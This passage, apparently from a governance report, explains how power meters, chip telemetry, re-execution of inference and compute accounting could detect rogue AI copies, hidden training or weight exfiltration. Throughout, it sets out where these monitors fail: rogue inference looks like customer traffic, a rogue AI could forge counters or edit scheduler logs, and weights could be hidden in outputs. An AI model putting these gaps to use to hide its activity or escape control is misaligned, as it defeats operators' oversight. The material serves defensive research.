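Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data to test detection at the level of a whole building. Their facility ran one large job, which took 90% of the computing load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. The detector had to determine from five minutes of meter readings whether the large job was training or inference.

The detector cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a frequency that stands out in piece after piece. It allows that frequency to drift, because real training slows down when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the inference cases would trigger it. The detector found every training run when the cycle was fairly steady, and 96% of runs when it drifted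 most. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter can be simple. Two readings a second were enough, provided each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

How well these results apply to a real building depends largely on the inference half of the simulation, which is the weaker half. Kimpson and colleagues found no existing model of the power inference draws, so they wrote their own and have not checked it against measured data. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%.

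In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 open models and 25 non-AI loads, one of which was an idle chip. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

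A single chip has no communication phase, so this classifier had to rely on other signs. The clearest was the weight update, which is limited by memory speed and therefore electrically quieter than the arithmetic around it. However, Gargiulo and Kulp used a simplified form of inference in which the chip processed inputs but generated no tokens. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the probe would separate training from a working chatbot service.

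*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) has the broadest set of measurements. Rahman and Tajdari needed no probe, because Nvidia chips already report figures such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They read nine of these figures once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

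Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, working from 30-second windows, was right 98.2% of the time. It flagged 98.9% of training, but it also wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work, which would mean many false alarms across a large fleet. When they held back one chip model at a time, the classifier still got more than 99% of undisguised cases right on the model it hadn't seen.

Detection was worse in all three studies when the researchers disguised the training. In the hardest cases, it fell to between roughly a quarter and nine-tenths of the samples.

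The best instrument depends on who might be hiding the computing. The verifier can own the building meter and the current probe, so they suit cases where the operator might lie. Chip counter readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls, and Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold only if nobody can forge the readings. Forgery is a much smaller problem for an honest cloud company checking on its customers, because customers control their own programs but not the underlying system that reads the counters. Such a company could start immediately, with no new hardware. In a developer's own cluster, a rogue AI might alter the counter readings, as it might alter the logs.

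### Why rogue inference raises no alarm

The researchers built all three detectors to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari say the question that matters for governance is whether a chip is training, and they group all other work together as "not training". Kimpson and colleagues treat inference as the innocent case in their simulation and use it to set the alarm threshold. A rogue AI population that plans, writes code and sends messages is running inference, as are the customers around it, so even a perfectly accurate detector would label its work "not training" and raise no alarm.

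Better instruments would not help much, because a chip's power depends on things that rogue and ordinary copies have in common. Wang and colleagues recorded 405 inference runs and used many of them to fit a formula for a chip's power draw while it serves a language model:

P = P₀ + S × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P₀ is the power draw when the model is loaded but has no requests, and S is the most that work can add to it. The function σ(z) gives the fraction of S in use, between 0 and 1. The quantity z rises with the size of the model and the number and length of requests in progress. The formula also adjusts for clock speed and number format. Half of the predictions of average power were within 2.7% of the measured value. The formula doesn't include who sent a request or what they wanted, and the small error suggests that neither affects average power much.

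The formula also implies that rogue copies would add very little power on a busy chip. For an H100 serving a model with 8 billion weights and about 500 tokens of context per request, going from 32 requests to 64 raises the power draw from about 550 to 594 watts, or 8%. Going from 128 to 256 adds only 3%, so rogue copies could make up half of the requests on that chip and barely change the power reading. Wang and colleagues found that extra work slows replies when a chip is near its limit, so customers' waiting times could be a better clue than power draw.

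A meter on the whole building does no better. The site that Wilkins and colleagues simulated draws 630 kilowatts on average, and its ordinary variation of 13% is about 80 kilowatts. By the earlier estimate, a thousand rogue copies with 25,000-token inputs would need about 55 kilowatts, which is less than that variation. Averaging over several weeks might reveal a small, steady increase, but gaining some customers would look the same. A separate method checks whether declared work explains the total energy, but even this constrains a dishonest operator only weakly, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

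Physical signals show the type of work and not its purpose, with one exception. Many large models send each token to a few of their many specialized parts, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of parts in use. But a monitor that used this pattern to infer purpose would in effect be reading customers' messages. Much of the appeal of power meters and chip counters is that they avoid this, and a provider willing to read messages could look at its own logs instead.

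### What a meter could still show

Physical measurement works best on a machine that should be idle. An H100 with a model loaded draws about 126 watts while it waits and about 440 watts when it handles a single request, according to the formula from Wang and colleagues. That difference is large enough to notice without a sophisticated classifier. Researchers have used similar measurements to detect cryptocurrency mining, which intruders often run on other people's computers. Rahman and Tajdari cite research that used processor counters to find covert mining, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite a detector that picks up the magnetic field of a chip that is mining.

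The alarm is useful only if somebody knows what the machine is supposed to be doing. The owner of a spare server knows it should be quiet. Large inference sites have quiet hours too, and in the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, power dropped toward the idle level overnight. Rogue copies running around the clock would keep power from dropping as far. A legitimate batch job scheduled overnight would do the same, so anyone checking the meter readings also needs a list of planned jobs.

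A group of copies working together might also make the load on different servers rise and fall at the same time. Wilkins and colleagues expect this of AI agents in general, because one finished request often triggers several more. These shared swings could make a large group of agents more visible in a building's total power use, but customers' agents would produce them too. None of the three classification studies tested for this effect.

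A meter may also pick up a change of model, such as when intruders replace a server's model with their own. Wilkins and colleagues found that a chip's power during inference clusters around 8 to 12 typical levels, which depend on the model and the hardware. But traffic changes power as well. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, doubling the size of the model has the same effect on power as going from 32 requests to 53. An owner who knows the number of requests could tell these two changes apart, but the meter reading alone is not enough.

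More detailed measurements can distinguish some models. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system called WAVE, which identified families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy. It used a diagnostic tool that makes programs run 13 to 54 times slower, so it could only be used for spot checks. Probes close to the chip have also revealed the structure of the model running on it. These measurements don't help if the rogue copies use the same model as the customers.

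Rogue copies might also begin to train, perhaps to improve themselves or to adapt a model to a new task. All three detectors would apply directly, and an alarm on machines reserved for inference would be strong evidence that something was wrong. Chip counters look better than a building meter for catching a small run, because each chip has its own readings, which activity elsewhere on the site can't mask. Kimpson and colleagues never gave their main training run less than a fifth of a site's computing load, and a few rogue chips in a large data center would use far less than that.

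An alarm that detects training is much less useful where training is routine. Research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, so the alarm would be on all the time in much of such a company's fleet. The owner would have to match each training job to a person who had approved it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers shift more computing to inference. A rogue population that became more capable by reasoning for longer, without changing its weights, would not produce the signal these detectors look for.

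## Checking that an inference server runs the model it declares

A server's outputs are better evidence of which model it is running than its power readings, which are unreliable for this. A verifier with a trusted copy of the declared model can rerun a sample of the declared requests and compare the text. This check, called re-execution, could expose an intruder who had swapped in another model or was altering the outputs to carry hidden data.

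### How re-execution works

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a system for a developer worried that someone has taken over one of its inference servers:

1. A gateway between the server and its users logs every prompt and output, along with the model version, the code version and the random seed.
2. A separate verification server draws a random sample from the log and runs it through a trusted copy of the model.
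3. Software scores how likely the declared model was to produce each token, and security staff investigate large discrepancies.

The seed matters because language models choose each token partly at random. The model gives every possible next token a score. In one common method, the software then adds a random amount to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The software generates all these random amounts from one starting number, the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same amounts and should pick the same token.

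The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged reply into the declared model together. At each position, it compares the logged token with the one the model would have picked after the same preceding text. It doesn't generate a new reply to compare with the logged one, because a single different token can change everything that follows. The check needs only the prefill stage, which typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as decoding.

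### Why honest re-runs differ

Chips round their results as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and the number of requests in the batch, which changes with traffic. When two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change which one the model outputs.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different replies. Individual tokens match much more often than whole replies. In the paper's own tests with a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

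To allow for the rest, they measure how far the logged token was from winning:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₗ + T·gₗ)

The subscript v marks the token the verifier would pick, and l marks the logged one. ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random amount from the seed, and T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to use. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If their totals are 12.31 and 12.29, δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. Rounding would hardly ever produce a gap of 3. Rinberg and colleagues turn the same comparison into a probability that rounding noise would have made the logged token win. In both versions, the verifier first measures honest traffic on trusted machines, then sets the alarm threshold outside the normal range.

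Most tokens match even when something is wrong, so the verifier has to combine many of them. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 300 tokens to detect a copy of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 1,000 to 5,000 for subtler changes. They tested altered versions of the declared model, and a different model should be easier to detect. But if the operator may use several kinds of chip, the range of normal results widens, and on one of their three models the smallest changes could no longer be detected.

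Operators have their own reasons to run these checks, such as finding bugs. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, which put Thai or Chinese characters into some English conversations.

### Slowing the theft of model weights

An intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary-looking replies. Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that any method could hide this way from the verifier. A position where the verifier would accept k different tokens can carry at most log₂ k bits of hidden information, so a position where it would accept only one token can carry none.

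The check was tested on two Llama and two Qwen open models, with 3 to 30 billion weights. Each model generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the check was set to wrongly flag only 0.01% of legitimate tokens, hidden data could take up less than 0.5% of the output's capacity. That makes stealing a model by this route at least 200 times slower, so a one-terabyte model that could otherwise be stolen in about a day would take more than 200 days.

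This matters for rogue AI because no copy can run outside the developer's control without the weights. Open models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity tests, which is about as long as a 200-day delay. By the time a thief had the whole model, an open one might be about as good, at least at hacking. But the delay shrinks as traffic grows, and a provider with ten times the traffic would get only about 20 days.

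The result covers only one way out. Someone could still copy the weights from a backup or a developer's machine. The check also wouldn't stop a model from revealing its own weights as part of its normal output, because the re-run would produce the same text. And it relies on several things staying out of the intruder's reach:

- the log, which must be complete and impossible to edit
- the verification server
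- the choice of which outputs to check
- the random seeds

A rogue AI with broad access to a developer's systems might reach more than one of these. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running several verification servers, isolated from one another and managed by separate teams.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about a dozen of the 125,000 tokens in 250 honest replies of 500 tokens each. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine flags over time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest policy: sounding the alarm at the first token in the most serious category. In at least 98% of their simulated runs, this policy raised a false alarm within 250 honest replies.

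Their own method keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After each reply, the verifier multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch too wide for rounding to be a likely cause, and 0 otherwise. q is the share of honest replies that contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly each reply changes the evidence. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A reply with a wide mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If the alarm threshold is 200, the chance that honest traffic ever reaches it is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the risk of having set q too low, which brings the limit to 1%.

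In their tests on four open models, this method never raised a false alarm. It caught the easier of two kinds of leak in every run, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. It did not catch some of the slowest leaks within 250 replies, and these might still carry a small secret, though hardly a whole model. The 1% limit holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration. A busy provider changes all of these often and would have to recalibrate each time.

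### How many outputs to check

The verifier can afford to check only a small sample if it is looking for something that happens often. Suppose it re-runs a random fraction q of all outputs (a different q from the one above), and a re-run exposes an altered output with probability d. Each altered output then has a probability of qd of giving the intruder away, and all n of them escape with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is

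1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ

With q = 0.1%, d = 0.9 and n = 5,000, this is about 99%. With only 500 altered outputs it is 36%.

The formula depends on the number of altered outputs, not the total number of outputs, and a large population of copies produces altered outputs quickly. A thousand copies, each writing 35 tokens a second in replies of 500 tokens, would finish 5,000 replies in just over a minute. If they were running an undeclared model on a server that logged everything, re-execution should find them almost at once. Even if re-running an output took as much computation as generating it, checking 0.1% of outputs would add only about 0.1% to the total computation.

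The formula's weak point is d. If the check can't detect a particular kind of alteration, d is zero for all outputs altered that way, and more sampling won't help, even though the formula treats each check as a separate chance to catch the intruder. One suspicious output may also be too little evidence to act on. According to Rinberg and colleagues, if 1% of outputs are altered, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The verifier needs a sample of 12,460 to have the same chance of including at least 100.

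### Secure hardware, proofs and decentralized checks

Re-execution requires the verifier to have the model's weights and a trustworthy log. Other methods work without one or both, but they usually require more resources.

Some chips can run a program in a sealed-off area and sign a statement of which program ran. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the model's weights. Ansari estimates that this attested hardware is two to three years from use for inference. Google and Nvidia already sell the underlying technology, but none of the four big providers Ansari reviewed offers it to customers who call a model over the internet. Ansari puts certificates for each output further off, at five to ten years. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) cites an overhead of 14 to 83% for a system that spot-checks its records inside secure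 hardware.

The verifier also has to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have found ways to get information out of such sealed areas. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a sturdier design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out and signs claims about the chip's work. Opening the case would erase the signing keys. They expected early versions to compromise on security. In April 2025, the existing secure mode on AI chips didn't yet work across several chips at once, as large models require.

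A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing anything about the weights. Ansari judged in September 2026 that this too was five to ten years away, because the proofs took far too much computing. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because *Sable* (Solberg 2026) describes a system that proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of that length. Proving every request would be expensive, but proving a random 0.1% of them would add only 4 to 5% to the cost of inference.

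Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The operator must also serve a whole-number version of the model, whose top choice of token matches the original's only 86% of the time, although it scored nearly as well on two standard tests. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and has handled a model with 400 billion of them. By default, however, a FlashProve proof covers just one token of a 1,024-token stretch of text, and the system can protect the weights for only a limited number of batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents a design without the limit on batches.

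Decentralized networks, in which strangers rent out their own chips, have no central operator to keep a log. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built and tested *VeriLLM*, a system in which randomly chosen members of the network re-run one another's work and report samples of the model's intermediate results. A program on a blockchain compares the samples, and disputed cases go to a second group. The paper estimates that checking takes about 1% as much computation as inference, which is much less than the speed advantage of prefill alone would suggest. The system works only if most checkers are honest, and a rogue group with its own chips has no reason to join.

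### What a perfect check would miss

Even if one of these methods never made a mistake, it would miss a rogue agent that uses an approved model through an approved account, because the outputs are exactly what the declared model should produce. It would also miss rogue copies inside the developer's own cluster if they run the company's model and their outputs go through the normal log. Finding either group requires checking account records to see who is making the requests and why.

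A cloud company that rents out bare machines can check outputs only if the customer declares a model and hands over the weights. On a hijacked server or a private cluster, nobody declares a model, so there is no log to sample from.

Matching outputs show that the logged work was genuine, but the server's chips may also have done work that was never logged. To rule that out, the verifier has to compare the logged work with all the computing the chips could have done.

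## Adding up declared work to find hidden work

Researchers call this comparison compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing a site could have done, subtracts the declared work it has confirmed, and asks whether the remainder could hold a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it from the operator's side. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain to break the rule. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

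Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from nuclear inspectors, who ask whether a country's declaration is both correct and complete. Re-execution tests correctness, which is enough for a rule that requires something, such as running the model a company advertises. A rule that forbids something, such as running rogue copies, also needs completeness, because a verifier has to account for everything the chips did and not only what the operator chose to report.

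Electric utilities solve a similar problem. Apart from small losses, the energy leaving a substation should equal the energy metered downstream, so a larger gap means that someone is drawing unmetered power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how BC Hydro used this method against cannabis farms in British Columbia, which were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The company compared readings from about 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100 chips with their cooling.

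The utility's sums work because energy is conserved, but computing has no similar conservation law. A joule can power very different amounts of arithmetic, and an hour on the same chip can produce a lot of work or almost none.

### Positive and negative claims

An operator can account for its chips' time with a positive claim, which states what the chips did, for example that 500 specific chips answered a specific set of requests with a particular model. It can instead make a negative claim, which states what the chips could not have done, so that nobody needs to know how they spent their time.

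Scher and Thiergart's most promising negative claim concerns a pod of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a slow connection to everything else. Chips in a large training run have to exchange far more data than the slow connection can carry, so a verifier can rule out the pod's involvement in such a run without seeing any code. But the connection is still fast enough for text to go in and out, because the proposal is meant to let ordinary inference continue. A rogue population needs only inference, so it could also run in the pod.

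Simpler claims about what a chip is not doing would help more. A chip without power can't run anything, and Petrie and colleagues expect that the monitoring processor in their design could confirm that a chip was idle or offline. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that run only approved programs, such as one particular model on one type of server. This would exclude unapproved models, but not extra copies of the approved one.

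Few chips at a busy inference site are switched off, so its accounts would consist almost entirely of positive claims. The verifier then has to work out how much of the site's capacity the declared work used.

### Converting work into chip-hours

Chip-hours are fairly easy to count. A meter on each server's power supply can show when the chips are active, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Declared work comes in other units, such as operations, and Baker and colleagues convert it like this:

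chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. There is no simple way to measure it from outside.

Suppose 1,000 chips run for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and each could do one unit of work an hour at peak speed. The operator declares 9,600 units. At 40% utilization, that work accounts for all 24,000 chip-hours. At 50%, it accounts for only 19,200, leaving 4,800 unexplained, which is equal to 200 chips running all day. If the verifier assumes 40% but the operator achieves 50%, the operator could use those 4,800 chip-hours for hidden work without being noticed. If the verifier assumes 50% but an honest operator achieves only 40%, the verifier falsely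 accuses the operator of hiding work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization achieved in practice, then helping honest operators reach it, perhaps with payment.

Another approach is to estimate the total number of operations from power readings and compare it with the declared number. Training complicates this, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inference doesn't normally have this gap, according to Baker and colleagues, so the method suits it better. The estimate still requires knowing how much energy an operation takes.

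The verifier could also check whether each chip's power readings match those expected from the declared job. Scher and Thiergart propose letting an inspector read the code briefly while recording the power pattern of approved work. Afterwards, the inspector would need only the power readings. This could reveal a switch to a different kind of job, but not rogue inference on the same model.

Privacy rules can create another gap in the accounting. Re-running inference requires stored prompts, which some customers don't want anyone to keep. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that storage would cost about 0.01% as much as inference. They consider exempting small customers, who would vouch for their own data instead. But a small customer might not notice if the operator answered with a somewhat smaller model than it claimed. The operator would then get credit for more computing than it had used,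 and could use the difference for something else.

### What a power reading can rule out

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a trusted power meter could not rule out when the operator lies. They assume that the verifier has some other way to confirm the declared work, and they express the result as a fraction of what the machine could do if it spent the whole period on the declared kind of work.

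The argument starts from energy:

1. The meter shows the total energy the machine used. This is the energy for declared work, plus the energy for any hidden work, plus overhead, which the machine draws however much it computes.
2. The verifier knows how many declared operations ran, but knows only a range for the energy each one took.
3. An honest operator's work might have cost as much as the top of that range, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level.
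4. The work might really have cost as little as the bottom of the range. The difference is energy that hidden work could have used without making the total suspicious.
5. Dividing that energy by the least that a hidden operation could cost gives the largest possible number of hidden operations.

If *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *u* is the width of the range in step 2, and *c* is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation, then

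energy limit = *h* × *u* ÷ *c* + an overhead term

The overhead term covers the verifier's uncertainty about what the machine draws regardless of its work.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If it runs at the same speed as declared work, it can't take up more than the share of capacity left over:

capacity limit = 1 − *h*

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the smaller one holds. Take invented values of 0.2 for *u* and 0.8 for *c*, and ignore overhead:

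| Declared use | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Most hidden work possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 60% | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Legitimate work makes hidden work easier to conceal, because every declared operation adds to the verifier's uncertainty about energy, but it also leaves the machine less time for anything else. In this example, the energy limit is the smaller one until declared use reaches 80%, so the amount of work that could be hidden rises up to that point. It then falls, because the capacity limit becomes the smaller one. A dishonest operator can choose how busy to be, so a verifier who wants a guarantee has to quote the figure from the worst row, 20%.

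Watching for longer doesn't improve the result, because it averages out random meter errors but not the uncertainty about energy per operation. Over a month, the energy in doubt grows in proportion to the site's total capacity, so it stays the same fraction of that capacity.

We can't rely on the growth of ordinary AI use to push every site toward the bottom of the table. More customers on a fixed number of chips would do that, but providers buy more chips as demand grows, and an inference chip with plenty of customers may still use little of its arithmetic capacity.

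### How full an inference chip is

Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while decoding often leaves them idle as the chip reads from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that decoding for a single conversation takes about two operations per byte of weights read. An H100 can do roughly 200 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so serving one conversation uses about 1% of its arithmetic capacity. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modeling study of chip designs, also finds 1% or less for small batches.

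Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured GPU utilization on a single H100 running four open models. The main calculations averaged 92% of the chip's peak rate during prefill and 9% during decoding with one to eight requests in a batch. When nearly all the input was already in the cache, as it often is for coding agents, the prefill rate fell to about 10% of peak in the smallest cases and averaged 33% in the larger ones. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) reports that decoding can run about as fast with half a chip's computing resources.

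Large batches close much of the gap because the hardware reads the weights once for many conversations. *LIMINAL* found that arithmetic became the limit in a few cases with large batches and short inputs. A well-run chatbot service may therefore use much more of its computing capacity than these small-batch figures suggest, but a service that promises fast replies or handles very long inputs may not.

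An operator who relies on the usual "busy" percentage could misjudge how much useful work a chip is doing. When Siavashi and colleagues ran one model with 32 requests in a batch, the reading was about 72%, which looks nearly full. But the chip handles this arithmetic in blocks of 64 rows, so half of the rows were empty. At the smallest batch sizes, the reading overstated the useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64. A separate program couldn't simply use the empty rows, because only more requests in the same batch can fill them.

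A rogue copy needs memory for its cache as well as spare arithmetic. Memory is often available. *Harvest* (2026) cites two weeks of measurements from a major cloud provider's inference cluster, where chips used 43% of their memory on average and the median was 29%. But a copy also needs memory bandwidth to fetch its data, and decoding uses bandwidth more heavily than any other resource. Hidden inference would compete for bandwidth with customers' requests, which could slow their replies. The capacity limit that Kimpson, Baker and Graham use counts only arithmetic, so it probably exaggerates how many rogue copies could fit on a chip that is already decoding. A limit based on memory bandwidth might be tighter.

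### The bound measured on real chips

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, by running multiplications whose number of operations they knew exactly. One operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number and how it uses them. A verifier who confirms the declared format can narrow the range to between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules.

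Overhead was also uncertain. With no work running, the chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on its state. Allowing for meter error widened this range to 41 watts. The lowest energy measured for an extra operation was 0.51 picojoules.

With these values, the worst-case bound on hidden work is 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, reached when declared work uses 42% of that capacity. The bound can exceed 1 because a chip can do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. A power meter and a confirmed number format therefore can't rule out a hidden workload larger than the chip's entire declared capacity. In a practical test, the researchers ran hidden work equal to 0.41 times declared capacity, and the meter's check didn't detect it.

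The bound falls when the verifier has more access or can justify further assumptions. The last column applies each result to a site with 100,000 chips:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case bound | Chips left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Power reading and number format | 1.16 | all 100,000 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 34,000 |
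| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as a measured language-model workload | 0.071 | 7,100 |
| Also that the chip stayed in use throughout, which narrows its possible overhead | 0.059 | 5,900 |

Re-execution shows whether the declared work is genuine, and it also lets the verifier measure how much energy that work takes, which removes most of the range in step 2. But the energy per operation changes with the chip's clock speed, so a verifier who can't observe the clock still has a bound of about 1, even after re-running everything. Kimpson, Baker and Graham know of no method ready for an outsider to use to confirm the clock speed, though they suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

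The last two improvements come from assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, not from any new instrument. The assumption about language models lowers the bound the most, but it rests on measurements of two arrangements of a single layer from one fairly small model. It still suits the search for a rogue population better than many other uses, because copies of a language model have to do real language-model arithmetic to be useful to the group. Another assumption, that hidden work uses the same number format as declared work, lowers the first bound to 0.66. It fits hidden training better than hidden inference, because operators commonly convert finished models to lower-precision formats.

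Even 5,900 chips is a lot. If the same fraction applied to a site full of H100s, those 5,900 chips could run about 118,000 copies with 25,000-token inputs, at the earlier rate of 20 copies per chip. The remainder would also be on the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their treaty scheme to catch.

Inference sites may use much less than 42% of their arithmetic, and there the overhead matters most. With declared use of 10%, the A100 values from the first row give

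0.1 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 0.47

More than half of this comes from the overhead term, 0.26. The verifier's uncertainty about the declared work contributes 0.21, which is probably too low for decoding, because the tests used work limited by arithmetic, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect energy use to vary more when a chip spends its time moving data. If we grant every row of the table, 10% declared use gives about 0.04, nearly all of it from overhead. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly would be especially useful at an inference site. In the worst case, it would lower the final bound from 0.059 to 0.030.

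### A bound is not an estimate

These figures don't estimate how much hidden work is likely. The bound depends on what the verifier can't see, not on anything the operator did, so an entirely honest site would get the same figure. A bound of 0.059 therefore doesn't mean that 5.9% of a site's computing, or any of it, is suspicious.

The method also assumes the worst case for every unknown at once, with the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all using as little energy as possible. Nobody has shown that one chip can reach all three minimums together. The true limit for a verifier with a meter and a confirmed number format lies between the demonstrated 0.41 and the calculated 1.16. The worst-case assumption is safe for an inspector because it never understates the room for hidden work, as long as the measured ranges hold.

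Those ranges may not hold elsewhere, because all the measurements come from one chip model in one cluster. The researchers weren't allowed to control the clock speed, so they didn't test how much it could widen the range. They also read energy from the chip's own counter, whereas a real verifier would use a meter on the power feed, which also picks up cooling and power-conversion losses. Both would probably make the bound worse.

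Multiplying by 100,000 chips is also only an illustration. Kimpson, Baker and Graham give no bound for a whole facility, where an operator can distribute work unevenly among chips that share power and cooling. However, they used only total energy. A verifier who also compared moment-to-moment changes in power with a declared schedule could probably rule out more hidden work.

A site might also power chips that are missing from its inventory. Parshall suggests ruling this out by combining the utility's method with meters inside declared data centers. On Caltech's campus, comparing meters at different levels of the network reduced background noise to about 4 to 5 kilowatts, so a group of 16 chips switching on, at 26 kilowatts, would stand out even in the daytime. This comparison can find an unmetered branch, but it can't show how much of a known server's power goes to hidden work.

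### An honest operator's own records

An honest operator can look up most of this instead of inferring it from a power meter. It has access to each chip's clock speed, number format and idle state. Its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, also records which chips it gave each job and when. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats all of these as unknown because a dishonest operator could misreport them, but a company searching its own data center for intruders has no reason to.

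In the earlier example of a site with 24,000 chip-hours a day, the scheduler might show 21,000 assigned to jobs, 2,400 idle and 300 lost to repairs. That leaves 300 unaccounted for, the equivalent of about 12 chips running all day. If those chips were drawing working power without a job, the operator would know which ones they were and could inspect them. An outside verifier with a bound of 0.059 would be unable to account for 59 chips at the same site and wouldn't know which ones they were.

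*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for cloud companies. For each customer, the company would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization and the time they were active. It would then add up the jobs and check them against the total chip-hours billed. This should catch a job that used chips without appearing on anyone's bill. Utilization is still the weak point in estimating how much work was done, and the misleading "busy" readings make it less reliable.

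A rogue AI that controls the scheduler could omit its own jobs from these records or give them innocent names. So even an honest operator benefits from a power meter that the scheduler can't alter, although the bound it gives is loose. The operator can check the meter against the scheduler's records. A chip listed as idle should not be drawing 440 watts, roughly what an H100 draws while answering a single request. The operator can also test a suspicion by stopping the declared jobs on some machines for a few minutes and seeing whether the power falls, which an outside inspector could rarely do. Baker and colleagues include pauses among the responses to ambiguous findings, after requests for clarification and closer investigation, but warn that pausing whole clusters could be very expensive.

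A rogue group is harder to detect inside a legitimate inference service. A scheduler may list the whole service as one approved job that occupies 5,000 chips around the clock, so every chip-hour is accounted for, whatever requests the service is answering. The operator then has to count in smaller units, for example by comparing the tokens its servers generated with the tokens in its request log. Requests that bypassed the log would show up as a difference. Otherwise the two counts should agree almost exactly, since tokens are counted in whole numbers.

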